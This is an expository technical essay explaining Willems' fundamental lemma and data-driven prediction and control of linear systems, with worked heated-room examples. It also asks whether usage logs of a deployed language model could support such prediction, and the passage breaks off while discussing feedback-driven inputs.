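# Predicting a black-box AI system from logged inputs and outputs: Willems' fundamental lemma and its limits

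## Systems as sets of trajectories, and what a log of a deployed model records

Willems' fundamental lemma is a theorem of systems theory, which studies how quantities change together over time. It applies to linear time-invariant (LTI) systems, which include simple circuits, springs and many industrial processes near their normal working point. One sufficiently varied recording of such a system's inputs and outputs captures everything the system can do over a finite stretch of time, so an engineer can predict new outputs by combining pieces of the recording, without building a model. Jan C. Willems and colleagues published the result in 2005.

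The lemma appeals to anyone working with a system they cannot see inside. A commercial large language model, a program that continues text, is such a system for the customers who use it over the internet. They rarely see more than what they send and what comes back, and many of them log these exchanges. Whether such a log could be used to predict a language model, as a recording can be used to predict a circuit, depends on what the theorem means by a system and on what the log contains.

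### Trajectories, linearity, time-invariance and state

Engineers usually draw a system as a box with an arrow going in and an arrow coming out. Willems found this picture awkward and proposed an alternative in the early 1980s. One fault of the box picture, as Markovsky, Huang and Dörfler explain in *Data-Driven Control Based on the Behavioral Approach*, is that it ignores starting conditions. The position of a mass depends on its initial position and velocity as well as on the force that pushes it. The picture also treats the input as the cause of the output, but physical laws often relate quantities without specifying which causes the other, as Ohm's law does for the voltage across a resistor and the current through it.

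In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Willems starts with every conceivable outcome and treats a model as "an exclusion law" that rules some of them out. The outcomes that remain make up the behaviour. Ohm's law, for example, allows only the pairs of voltage and current with $V = RI$. The textbook passage that Lynch (2023) reproduces in *Introduction to Introduction to Mathematical Systems Theory* uses the example of Kepler's laws, which exclude non-elliptical planetary orbits.

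Each outcome of a dynamical system is a trajectory, the whole sequence of its inputs and outputs over time. The system's behaviour is the set of all trajectories it can produce. Markovsky and Dörfler write in *Behavioral systems theory in data-driven analysis, signal processing, and control* that "a dynamical system is a set of trajectories". Equations are one way to specify this set. A recording may be another, because it consists of members of the set.

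A savings account is enough to illustrate the remaining definitions. Let $u(t)$ be the deposit in month $t$ and $y(t)$ the balance at the start of that month, and let the bank pay one per cent a month:

$$y(t+1) = 1.01\,y(t) + u(t).$$

A system is *linear* if any weighted sum of its trajectories is also a trajectory. Adding the deposits and balances of two accounts month by month gives a possible history of a third account. Multiplying a history by three also gives a possible history, and so does multiplying it by minus one, if overdrafts cost the same one per cent. If the bank pays two per cent on balances above £10,000, the system is not linear, because two accounts of £6,000 together earn less than one account of £12,000.

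A system is *time-invariant* if the law linking inputs to outputs stays the same, so that a trajectory moved to a later date is still a trajectory. A savings account stops being time-invariant if its interest rate changes in June, but not if the customer saves more every December, because that changes only the deposits. Time-invariance is different from stationarity, which statisticians define as a signal's distribution staying the same over time. A time-invariant system can receive non-stationary inputs.

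The *state* is a summary of the past that suffices, together with the future inputs, to fix the future outputs. For the account it is the current balance. Two accounts with equal balances and equal deposits from now on have equal futures, however different their pasts. In *The Intrinsic State Variable in Fundamental Lemma* (2025) the state serves as a test of whether the past of one trajectory can join onto the future of another. The *order*, $n$, is the smallest number of state variables that will do: one for the account, two for an object pushed along a line, which needs a position and a velocity. An LTI system of finite order has the form

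$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t),$$

where $x(t)$ is the list of state variables and $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are fixed matrices.

An observer often cannot see a system's state but can use recent history instead. For example, two successive positions of a moving object give its velocity. According to *Behavioral Systems Theory Meets Machine Learning* (2026), a long enough initial stretch of trajectory, together with the inputs that follow, uniquely determines the future outputs of a time-invariant system. The length required is called the lag, and in an LTI system it never exceeds the order. In data-driven prediction, this initial stretch is called the initial window.

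The trajectories of a linear system with $m$ inputs over $L$ time steps form a space of dimension $mL + n$, provided $L$ is at least as long as the lag. A year of the savings account is a list of 24 numbers, twelve deposits and twelve balances, but the deposits and the opening balance, 13 numbers in all, determine the whole list. Every possible year is therefore a linear combination of any thirteen recorded years, as long as none of the thirteen is a combination of the others.

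### Five throws and no laws of motion

In their tutorial, Markovsky and colleagues apply this to an object thrown through the air. The object moves in a vertical plane under gravity and friction proportional to its velocity, so four numbers describe its start, two for position and two for velocity. Predicting its path from physics requires Newton's second law, the strength of gravity and the friction coefficient. They instead use five recorded throws and solve for five weights $g_1, \dots, g_5$ that sum to one and combine the recorded starts into the start of the new throw. Matching the start gives four equations, and the condition on the sum gives a fifth. Applying the same weights to the complete recorded paths produces the new path. The five starts must differ enough for the equations to have a single solution.

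The sum-to-one condition takes care of gravity. Every recorded throw contains the same downward acceleration, and the combination has to contain it exactly once.

A smaller version can be worked out by hand. If we track only height, ignore friction and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, three throws are enough. One second after release, a ball dropped from the edge of a cliff is 5 metres below the edge. A ball thrown upward from the edge at 10 metres per second is 5 metres above it, and so is a ball dropped from a platform 10 metres above the edge. We can predict the height of a ball thrown upward from the platform at 10 metres per second by weighting these three throws by −1, 1 and 1, in that order, and adding them. The weights sum to one and give the right starting height and speed. The predicted height after one second is −(−5) + 5 + 5 = 15 metres above the edge, which matches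 Newton's laws.

Markovsky and colleagues also added random noise to 20 simulated throws and compared this direct method with a standard one that first estimates a model from the data. Over 100 runs, the direct method had the smaller average error at every noise level. They suggest that systems with constant acceleration belong to a class that standard estimation handles badly, so the advantage may not hold for other systems.

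The method does not use Newton's laws, but it does require knowing that the system is linear apart from one constant term and that four numbers describe the start of a throw. With drag that grows as the square of speed, a weighted sum of paths would no longer be a path. The lemma has the same requirements, but a single long recording, cut into overlapping windows, can replace the separate throws.

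### A language model as an input-output system

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the preceding text it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit $z_i$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Raising the temperature setting $\tau$ spreads the probabilities out, and lowering it concentrates them on the top-scoring token. The software then draws one token at random, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The model thus maps prompts "to distributions rather than points" (*Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations*, 2026), and a logged response is one draw from such a distribution.

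Control theorists have begun to treat this loop as a dynamical system, a literature that Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) review in *When control meets large language models*. With one token as the time step, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025), in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, write it as

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + bu(t), \qquad y(t) = \phi(x(t)), \qquad u(t) = \pi(y(t)).$$

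The state $x(t)$ is the context, meaning the last $c$ tokens of text. The matrix $A$ shifts the window by one place and drops the oldest token, and $b$ inserts the new one. The neural network $\phi$ computes the scores, and $\pi$ picks a token from them. The shift is linear, but the network and the choice of token are nonlinear. In one respect the language model is easier to study than a circuit, because its state is text that an observer could read if all of it is visible.

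The system is time-invariant as long as the weights, the window and the sampling settings stay fixed. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a model is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Those probabilities do not change over time. The paper's toy model has two tokens and a window of three, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts, and one 14-by-14 table of probabilities describes the model completely. The corresponding table for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about $10^{9632}$ nonzero entries, compared with about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text.

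The Markov chain is linear in the sense that multiplying a list of probabilities, one for each possible context, by the table gives the probabilities one step later. This linearity helps little, because the system has a state variable for every context, far more than any log could cover, and the log records the texts drawn, not the probabilities over all contexts.

For conversations a whole turn is the more natural time step. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, define a dialogue process as "a stochastic discrete-time, nonlinear control system". An initial prompt $x_0$ starts it, and then

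$$x_t = \phi(H_t), \qquad y_t = h(x_t).$$

Here $H_t$ is the history before turn $t$, which contains the initial prompt, every earlier response and every earlier intervention, such as a message from the user. For $t \geq 1$, $x_t$ is the model's response. The symbol $\phi$ now stands for the model together with its sampling, and $h$ is a readout map that turns a response into a measured value, such as its length in characters. Cheng and colleagues use repeated sampling to estimate which values of $y$ a user can bring about, and they assume nothing about the system except that the measured values are bounded.

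They also point out that prompts are discrete, so the values a user can reach are countable, meaning they could be put in a list, even if the list never ended. A dialogue system therefore can't be exactly linear, because a linear system with any nonzero trajectory contains every real multiple of that trajectory, and there are too many real numbers to list. The trajectories of a dialogue could still lie inside the behaviour of some larger linear system, or close to it. This is the best case for a linear method applied to text, and *Machines that Predict Trajectories from Templates* (De Persis and Tesi, 2026) analyses it for nonlinear systems in general.

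### What the log holds

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording how software runs, shows fairly well what an orderly log contains. Each record represents one call to a model, and its name combines the type of operation with the name of the requested model. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, recommends adding the name of the model that responded and the number of input and output tokens. OpenTelemetry lists the model's output messages and the system instructions as "Opt-In", so a log includes them only if someone has switched them on.

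| Item | Role in the system | Usual presence in a log |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Input | Yes, if the log keeps text |
| Response | Output, one random draw | Yes, if the log keeps text |
| Date and time | Order of the time steps | Yes |
| Log-probabilities of tokens | The distribution behind the draw | Only where the provider offers them and the customer asks |
| System prompt | Part of the state | Seldom, outside the operator's own records |
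| Retrieved text and tool results | Further inputs, then part of the state | Often missing |
| Model version | Identity of the system | A name, sometimes with a date |

An example record in the OpenTelemetry conventions shows why missing items matter. A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather service, the service returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model uses this to answer. A log with only the question and the answer would omit the service's reply, which caused the answer. The next day, the same question might get a different answer from an unchanged model. The conventions have separate fields for documents that software retrieves and adds to the prompt, but an outside customer cannot fill them in if the provider does the retrieving. A model's name also doesn't establish which system produced a response, since providers change what they serve.

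The system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the user's text, causes a subtler difficulty. Two conversations can match word for word while the states behind them differ, and then no initial window taken from the log can distinguish them. Liu and colleagues prove that an observer can reconstruct the state of a standard model from its output once the output fills the context window. They also tested GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, two small, old models, with hidden system prompts of a single token, always selecting the highest-scoring next token. For some user prompts, about 35 per cent of the hidden prompts led GPT-2 to produce identical text, even over 100 tokens, and about 20 per cent did so for Llama-2-7B. A user prompt optimised to expose the difference reduced the largest such group to about 1 per cent in GPT-2. Real system prompts run to many tokens and presumably leave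 more traces, so these percentages do not apply to current products, although the difficulty remains.

### From text to numbers, and the question

This mathematics involves scaling and adding trajectories, so each prompt and response must first be converted to numbers. The simplest choice is a readout like the one in *GenCtrl*, such as a length, a sentiment score, or a 1 for a refusal and a 0 for an answer. A text embedding, a vector of numbers that represents a piece of text, retains more information. Log-probabilities, where available, describe the model's output before the random draw.

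The choice of readout is part of the system under study. In *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026), one function maps the model's internal state to a token, and a second function, supplied by an embedding model, maps the token to a vector. Replacing the embedding model therefore changes the recorded trajectories even though the language model is the same. A readout can also be too coarse. If a log reduces each message to its length, a request for a poem and a request for a tax calculation may become the same input, and the difference between the replies will look like noise.

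These choices make the question well defined. Can a weighted combination of windows from a numerical log of past inputs and outputs predict the responses in a new conversation, given a recent stretch of that conversation and the inputs still to come, as it can for an LTI system?

Nine searches of arXiv and the web, up to December 2026, found no published work that applies the lemma directly to language-model logs. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since failed attempts are seldom published. In the closest work from control theory, De Persis and Tesi use a library of stored trajectories to predict how a given trajectory continues, without knowing which of several systems produced it. They compare this task to sequence completion by transformers, the networks behind most language models. But their library comes from dynamical systems without inputs, not from conversations. *A Measure-Theoretic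 Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) extends the lemma from single trajectories to probability distributions over trajectories. This suits random outputs better, but the system must still be LTI and the recording free of noise.

*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) treats the embedded tokens of a response as a trajectory, but it fits explicit linear models to the trajectory and uses them to detect false statements. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) comes closer to the idea of the lemma. It reports that one can generate text from a language model by querying it only on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, because a table of the model's logits has approximately low rank, meaning that a few of its rows nearly determine the others. The method requires the experimenter to choose the prompts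 and see the logits, neither of which an ordinary log allows.

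## The fundamental lemma and how it predicts from recorded data

Predicting the path of a thrown object took five separate throws. A factory or power grid rarely allows repeated experiments, but it runs continuously and leaves one long record. In *A note on persistency of excitation*, Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005) showed when pieces of a single record can replace all the separate experiments an engineer might want. They intended the result as theory for system identification, which means estimating a system's equations from data. According to Markovsky and Dörfler, it went almost uncited until 2018. Control engineers then began using it to avoid estimating the equations, and it became known as the fundamental lemma.

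### One recording, cut into windows

A heated room will serve as the example throughout. Let $y(t)$ be the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than the air outside at hour $t$. Half of this difference leaks away every hour, and a heater adds $u(t)$ degrees, with cooling counted as negative:

$$y(t+1) = 0.5\,y(t) + u(t).$$

Like the savings account, the system has one input and order one. Somebody records seven hours, during which the heater runs once.

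| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input $u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output $y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Because the room is time-invariant, any three consecutive hours of the record form a three-hour trajectory in their own right. The record contains five such windows, starting at hours 1 to 5. The Hankel matrix sets them side by side. For a signal $w$ recorded over $T$ steps and a window length $L$, it is

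$$\mathcal H_L(w)=\begin{bmatrix} w(1)&w(2)&\cdots&w(T-L+1)\\ w(2)&w(3)&\cdots&w(T-L+2)\\ \vdots&\vdots&&\vdots\\ w(L)&w(L+1)&\cdots&w(T)\end{bmatrix}.$$

With the inputs stacked above the outputs, the room's record gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}\mathcal H_3(u)\\ \mathcal H_3(y)\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1&0.5\\0&0&1&0.5&0.25\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each column lists the three inputs and then the three outputs from one window. Because the room is linear, every weighted sum of the columns is a three-hour history that the room could produce.

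Conversely, every possible three-hour history of the room is one of these sums, though this is less obvious. The possible histories form a space of dimension $mL+n$, which here is $3+1=4$, for three hours of heating and one starting temperature. The leftmost column is zero, but the other four are linearly independent, so they span this space. An experimenter can use the lemma to guarantee that the columns span the space before seeing any output.

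### The statement

The lemma concerns trajectories of length $L$ in a system with $m$ inputs and order $n$. It has four conditions.

- The record is exact, with no noise in the inputs or the outputs.
- The system that produced it is linear and time-invariant.
- The system is controllable. Whatever it has been doing, suitable inputs can bring it onto any other of its trajectories within a finite time.
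- The recorded input is persistently exciting of order $L+n$, meaning that its Hankel matrix with windows of length $L+n$ has full row rank.

If all four hold, a list of inputs $\bar u$ and outputs $\bar y$ over $L$ steps is a trajectory of the system if and only if

$$\begin{bmatrix}\mathcal H_L(u)\\ \mathcal H_L(y)\end{bmatrix} g=\begin{bmatrix}\bar u\\ \bar y\end{bmatrix}$$

for some list of weights $g$. The recorded windows therefore span exactly the system's trajectories of length $L$.

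A matrix has full row rank when no row is a weighted sum of the others. For an input, this means that no fixed linear relation links $L+n$ consecutive values all the way through the record. A constant input already fails at order 2, because $u(t+1)-u(t)$ is always zero. A pure sine wave fails at order 3, since any two consecutive samples determine the next. The room has $L+n=4$, and the four-hour windows of its input are

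$$\mathcal H_4(u)=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\\0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{bmatrix},$$

which has full row rank. One pulse, with enough quiet on either side, is sufficiently varied for this purpose.

The shape of the matrix also gives the minimum length of the record. With windows of length $L+n$, the Hankel matrix of the input has $m(L+n)$ rows and $T-(L+n)+1$ columns. Full row rank requires at least as many columns as rows, so

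$$T-(L+n)+1\;\ge\; m(L+n), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad T\;\ge\;(m+1)(L+n)-1.$$

For the room, the bound is $2\times 4-1=7$ hours, which is the length of the record. Meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient, because a constant input fails however long it lasts.

The minimum number of recorded turns grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, which can be large for text. For example, if each user message becomes a vector of 1,000 numbers, the system has order 100, and the windows are ten turns long, the minimum is $1{,}001\times110-1=110{,}109$ turns.

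No single conversation lasts that long, but the lemma does not need one continuous record. In *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets*, van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues (2020) place the Hankel matrices of several records side by side and require only the combined matrix to have full row rank. A record of length $T_i$ adds $T_i-(L+n)+1$ columns, so $q$ records need a total length of at least $(L+n)(m+q)-q$. The same method works for a record with gaps. In one of their examples, a 20-step record of a second-order system has missing samples, which leaves intact pieces of five, six and six steps. For $L=3$ the minimum total is $5\times4-3=17$ steps, which is exactly the combined length of the pieces. Each piece must still be at least $L+n$ steps long to contribute a column. In the text illustration that means conversations of at least 110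 turns, and very few people talk to a language model for that long.

### Why it holds

A window's outputs are a linear function of its starting state and inputs, so if a weighted sum of recorded windows matches a given starting state and inputs, it also gives the right outputs. The remaining step is to prove that the recorded starting states and inputs are independent enough for weighted sums of them to reach every combination of starting state and inputs.

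They may fail to be. Let the heater repeat the pattern 7, 0, 0 indefinitely, and let the room start at 2 degrees. The temperatures are then 2, 8, 4, 2, 8, 4 and so on. However long the recording runs, it contains only three different three-hour windows, and three windows can't span a space of dimension four. The record also obeys a relation that is no law of the room. In every window,

$$7y(t)=2u(t)+4u(t+1)+8u(t+2),$$

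as if the present temperature depended on heating still to come. This is an accident of the schedule. But weighted sums of the windows all inherit it, and so they cannot represent a room at 4 degrees with planned inputs of 2, −1 and 0.

The proof consists of showing that persistent excitation of order $L+n$ excludes every accident of this kind. For a system of order one, $x(t+1)=ax(t)+bu(t)$, it takes a few lines. Suppose the record did obey some relation between the state at the start of each window and the inputs within it:

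$$\xi x(t)+\eta_1u(t)+\eta_2u(t+1)+\dots+\eta_Lu(t+L-1)=0.$$

Write the same relation one step later, replace $x(t+1)$ by $ax(t)+bu(t)$, and subtract $a$ times the original. The state drops out, leaving

$$(\xi b-a\eta_1)u(t)+(\eta_1-a\eta_2)u(t+1)+\dots+(\eta_{L-1}-a\eta_L)u(t+L-1)+\eta_Lu(t+L)=0.$$

This relation links $L+1$ consecutive inputs. If the input is persistently exciting of order $L+1$, every coefficient must be zero. The last coefficient gives $\eta_L=0$, the one before it then gives $\eta_{L-1}=0$, and so on down to $\eta_1=0$. This leaves $\xi b=0$. If the input affects the state, $b\neq 0$, so $\xi=0$ and the supposed relation has only zero coefficients. For the heater with the repeating schedule, the same steps give $8u(t)-8u(t+3)=0$, which means that the schedule repeats every three hours.

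With $n$ state variables, the substitution has to go $n$ steps forward before the state can be eliminated, and the resulting relation spans $L+n$ inputs. The proof by van Waarde and colleagues eliminates the state in this way, using the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, by which the $n$th power of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix is a linear combination of its lower powers. The original proof starts from the system's laws instead. It counts the linear relations that all recorded windows satisfy and shows that these laws account for all of them.

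Willems and his co-authors called the need for order $L+n$ "interesting, and somewhat surprising", since the windows are only $L$ steps long. Much later, Markovsky, Prieto-Araujo and Dörfler explained it in *On the persistency of excitation*. They show that, for a single input, the additional $n$ orders guard against special starting states, from which the output follows the input's pattern immediately and reveals none of the system's own dynamics. The room that starts at 2 degrees is in such a state. Had it started at zero, its gradual approach to the repeating pattern would have supplied the missing fourth direction. They also simulated a random fourth-order system with windows of five steps and inputs exciting of order 5, 8 and 9. From a random starting state, the windows spanned the full space in all three cases. From the special starting state, they did so only with order 9.

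So the condition is often stricter than necessary for a given record, but for systems with one input, it cannot be relaxed without losing the guarantee for some starting states. The same paper conjectures that a lower order suffices for systems with several inputs.

The proof used controllability in its last step, through $b\neq 0$. Without it, prediction can fail. Suppose the room's thermometer has an error that shrinks by a tenth every hour regardless of the heating. The error is part of the system's state, since it affects future readings, but no input can change it. If it happened to be zero throughout the recording, it is zero in every window, and no weighted sum of windows can reproduce a later day on which the thermometer is off. More heating would not help, because the experimenter would need a record that started with an error. The method for thrown objects needed throws with different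 starts for the same reason, since those objects had no input at all.

Some later work loosens these requirements. For example, *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) extends the lemma to systems that are not controllable and to inputs that excite the system less.

### From windows to a prediction

The lemma describes complete trajectories, but a forecaster knows only the recent past and the planned inputs. *Data-driven simulation and control* (2008) introduced a way to compute the future outputs directly from a recorded trajectory. Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler later built this method into a controller, and the notation below is theirs.

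The window of length $L$ consists of an initial window of $T_{\text{ini}}$ steps followed by a horizon of $N$ steps, so $L=T_{\text{ini}}+N$. In the Hankel matrices, the rows for the first $T_{\text{ini}}$ steps form the past blocks $U_p$ and $Y_p$, and the rows for the last $N$ steps form the future blocks $U_f$ and $Y_f$.

1. Find weights $g$ that reproduce everything known, namely the inputs and outputs of the initial window and the planned inputs:

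$$\begin{bmatrix}U_p\\Y_p\\U_f\end{bmatrix}g=\begin{bmatrix}u_{\text{ini}}\\y_{\text{ini}}\\u\end{bmatrix}.$$

2. Apply the same weights to the recorded future outputs. The prediction is $y=Y_fg$.

At no point does the forecaster estimate $A$, $B$, $C$ or $D$, or even the state.

Many sets of weights usually solve the equations in step 1, because the record has more columns than the trajectories have dimensions. They all give the same prediction if the initial window is at least as long as the system's lag. The difference between any two solutions, applied to the record, is itself a trajectory, with zero inputs throughout and zero outputs in the initial window. In a linear system, if the input is zero and the output has been zero for at least the lag, the output stays at zero, so the two solutions predict the same future outputs.

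An initial window shorter than the lag does not determine the prediction uniquely. For example, a coasting trolley observed once, at 10 metres, could be standing still or moving at 2 metres per second, and the equations have solutions for both. The lag is seldom known, so the safe choice is an initial window as long as an upper bound on the system's order. This requires a larger $L$ and a longer record.

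### The heated room, worked through

The room is now 4 degrees warmer than the air outside. The plan is to heat by 2 degrees this hour and cool by 1 degree the next. What will the temperatures be?

The lag is one, so a single hour suffices as the initial window: output 4, input 2. The other two hours of the three-hour window are the future. The planned input for the first of them is −1. The input in the final hour can affect only temperatures beyond the window, so any value will do, and zero is convenient. Writing $g_1$ to $g_5$ for the weights on the five recorded windows, the four equations in step 1 are

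$$g_4=2,\qquad g_5=4,\qquad g_3=-1,\qquad g_2=0.$$

They match, in order, the current input, the current temperature, the input of −1 and the final input of zero. The weight $g_1$ does not appear because every entry in its window is zero, so it can take any value. The table shows the whole computation.

| Recorded window | Inputs | Outputs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 1–3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | any |
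| Hours 2–4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Hours 3–5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | −1 |
| Hours 4–6 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 2 |
| Hours 5–7 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 |
| **Weighted sum** | 2, −1, 0 | 4, **4**, **1** | |

The predicted temperatures are $2\times1+4\times0.5=4$ degrees after one hour and $-1\times1+2\times0.5+4\times0.25=1$ degree after two. The room's equation gives the same temperatures, $0.5\times4+2=4$ and then $0.5\times4-1=1$. The forecast did not use that equation, and no recorded temperature exceeded 1 degree. In a linear system, small experiments are as informative as large ones if the measurements are exact.

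This record could have begun an hour later, because its first window contributes nothing. But the extra hour is needed for some other starting temperatures. If a six-hour record with inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 had started at −8 degrees, its outputs would have been −8, −4, −2, 0, 0, 0. The pulse cancels the remaining cold exactly, so the last window is all zeros and only three useful windows are left. In a seven-hour record, some starting temperatures can still make the last window all zeros, but the added first window then shows the room warming without any heating, which supplies the missing information.

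Longer forecasts need longer windows and therefore more data, unless the forecaster predicts a few steps, uses the result as a new initial window and predicts again. Markovsky and Dörfler recommend this for long horizons. The shortest possible window is one step longer than the lag. For the room, that is two hours, and by the length formula a five-hour record is then enough. With windows this short, the method predicts one step at a time, and Markovsky and Dörfler regard it as effectively a model-based approach.

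### Simulation and control

Simulation means computing a system's response to given inputs without running it, as with the room. The tutorial by Markovsky and colleagues includes a harder case, a random system of order 100 with one input and one output. From a noise-free record of 319 steps, they computed the first ten steps of its response to a constant input with an error of about $10^{-10}$, which is rounding error. For a record this short, a standard identification routine in Matlab allowed a model of order 59 at most, and that model's predictions were wrong. With an initial window of 100 steps, the length formula requires a record of 419 steps. Markovsky and colleagues could use 319 because they checked the rank of the recorded windows directly, which is a weaker requirement than guaranteeing that rank in advance. The comparison illustrates how little exact data the method needs, although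 exact data for a system of order 100 are hard to get outside a simulation.

Control uses the same equation, but the engineer specifies the desired outputs and solves for inputs that achieve them, instead of fixing the future inputs and solving for the outputs. Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler (2018) proposed a method based on this idea, called DeePC, in *Data-Enabled Predictive Control*. At each moment, the controller searches for weights $g$ that give a trajectory that continues the latest measurements, respects limits on inputs and outputs, and stays close to a target with little control effort. It applies the first input or first few inputs, measures what happens, and solves the problem again.

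Standard model predictive control follows the same cycle but uses an explicit model instead of the recorded windows. Coulson and colleagues prove that both controllers compute identical inputs for a controllable LTI system if the record is exact and both use the same convex limits and cost functions.

They then tested DeePC on a simulated quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors. Its dynamics are nonlinear, and they added noise to its measurements. The model has 12 state variables and four inputs. With an initial window of one step and a horizon of 30, the formula gives $5\times(1+30+12)-1=214$ samples, so they collected 214, a little over 21 seconds of random rotor thrusts. The competing controller first fitted a 12-state linear model to the data and then planned with it. Across 30 repetitions of a simple manoeuvre, DeePC did better on the control objective and broke the position limits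 less. The lemma does not guarantee this result, because the noise and nonlinearity violate two of its conditions, and the controller relied on added penalty terms to cope with them. The test was also narrow, with one simulated aircraft and one competing method. It does show that the method can tolerate some departure from its assumptions when a controller corrects the system's course every fraction of a second, which a forecaster who only watches the system cannot do.

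### What the method still assumes

Engineers often call such methods model-free, which is accurate if a model means a set of equations with parameters. Markovsky and colleagues find the term misleading. Willems' theory defines a model as a set of possible trajectories, and by that definition the recorded windows and all their weighted sums are a model with the same content as the equations.

As with the thrown objects, the method also assumes that the system belongs to a particular class, here LTI systems. We must know an upper bound on the system's order before we can decide how long and how varied the recording must be. We can't verify controllability from the record either. If the assumed order is too low and the record too short, Coulson and colleagues expect the windows to describe a simpler linear system that only approximates the real one. Researchers have extended the lemma to other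 classes, for example in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (Shang, Cortés and Zheng, 2024), but each extension replaces linearity with a different assumption about the system.

The heated room shows how much depends on this. Suppose that $u$ is not an amount of heat but the current through an electric heater, whose heat output grows with the square of the current:

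$$y(t+1)=0.5\,y(t)+u(t)^2.$$

The recorded currents were all 0 or 1, which equal their own squares, so both laws would produce exactly the same seven-hour record. The calculation would therefore again forecast 4 degrees and then 1 degree for currents of 2 and −1, but under the squared law the room would actually reach 6 degrees and then 4. A single recorded hour at a current of 2 would have distinguished the two laws.

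## Persistent excitation and what ordinary usage logs lack

Persistent excitation is a condition meant for experimenters, who choose the inputs. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) calls the fundamental lemma "an experiment design result", meaning that it guides the choice of inputs before any data exist. An analyst working from a deployed language model's log did not choose the inputs. Users wrote them for their own purposes, often in reply to the model's previous answer. It is therefore unclear how much of the system's behaviour the log contains.

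### What the record must contain

In the simplest case, there is one unknown number $\theta$ and one measurement $y=\varphi\theta$, where $\varphi$ is the input. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) proves in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the measurement determines $\theta$ if and only if $\varphi$ is not zero. If the input is zero, the measurement is zero whatever $\theta$ is.

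A system with memory needs more than a nonzero input. Suppose the heater in the room, whose law is $y(t+1)=0.5\,y(t)+u(t)$, adds one degree every hour. Then

$$\mathcal H_3(u)=\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1&\cdots\\1&1&1&\cdots\\1&1&1&\cdots\end{bmatrix},$$

which has rank 1 however long the record is. The temperature climbs from 0 through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2 degrees, and this climb contributes one more direction, so the windows of inputs and outputs together have rank 2. The room's three-hour trajectories fill a space of dimension 4. A monitoring script that sends a model the same prompt every hour produces a log of this kind. An analyst can learn from it how the answers to that prompt vary, but nothing about other prompts.

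Someone who already has a record can skip the condition on the input and examine the windows themselves. If $L$ is at least as long as the lag, as Markovsky and colleagues explain in *On the persistency of excitation*, the windows represent every trajectory of length $L$ exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}\mathcal H_L(u)\\ \mathcal H_L(y)\end{bmatrix}=mL+n.$$

This direct rank condition is both necessary and sufficient, and it does not require a controllable system. Shorter records, such as the last six hours of the room's record, can meet it, but nobody can check it until the outputs have been recorded.

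The input must still be persistently exciting of order $L$, because the inputs alone must fill $mL$ of the dimensions. The lemma requires $n$ more orders to guard against special starting states, but *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* shows that fewer sometimes suffice. At best, the number of extra orders falls to the degree of the minimal polynomial of $A$, the lowest-degree nonzero polynomial $p$ with $p(A)=0$. In a building of 100 identical rooms, each with its own heater, $A$ is 0.5 times the identity matrix and the minimal polynomial is $z-0.5$, so the input needs order $L+1$ instead of $L+100$. If every room leaks heat at a different rate, the degree is 100 and the input needs the full order $L+100$.

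An outsider does not know the minimal polynomial of a black box. *A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) proves that the original condition cannot be weakened without this knowledge. If an input is not persistently exciting of order $L+n$, then for some controllable system of order $n$ and some starting state, the recorded windows miss part of the system's behaviour. Such an input may still be enough for the particular system being studied, but only that system's outputs can show whether it is.

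### Users who react to the answers

Suppose somebody adjusts the heater by looking at the thermometer, and always cools by a quarter of the current reading, so that $u(t)=-0.25\,y(t)$. The room then follows $y(t+1)=0.25\,y(t)$. Starting from 16 degrees, five hours of data give three windows:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\mathcal H_3(u)\\ \mathcal H_3(y)\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-4&-1&-0.25\\-1&-0.25&-0.0625\\-0.25&-0.0625&-0.015625\\16&4&1\\4&1&0.25\\1&0.25&0.0625\end{bmatrix}.$$

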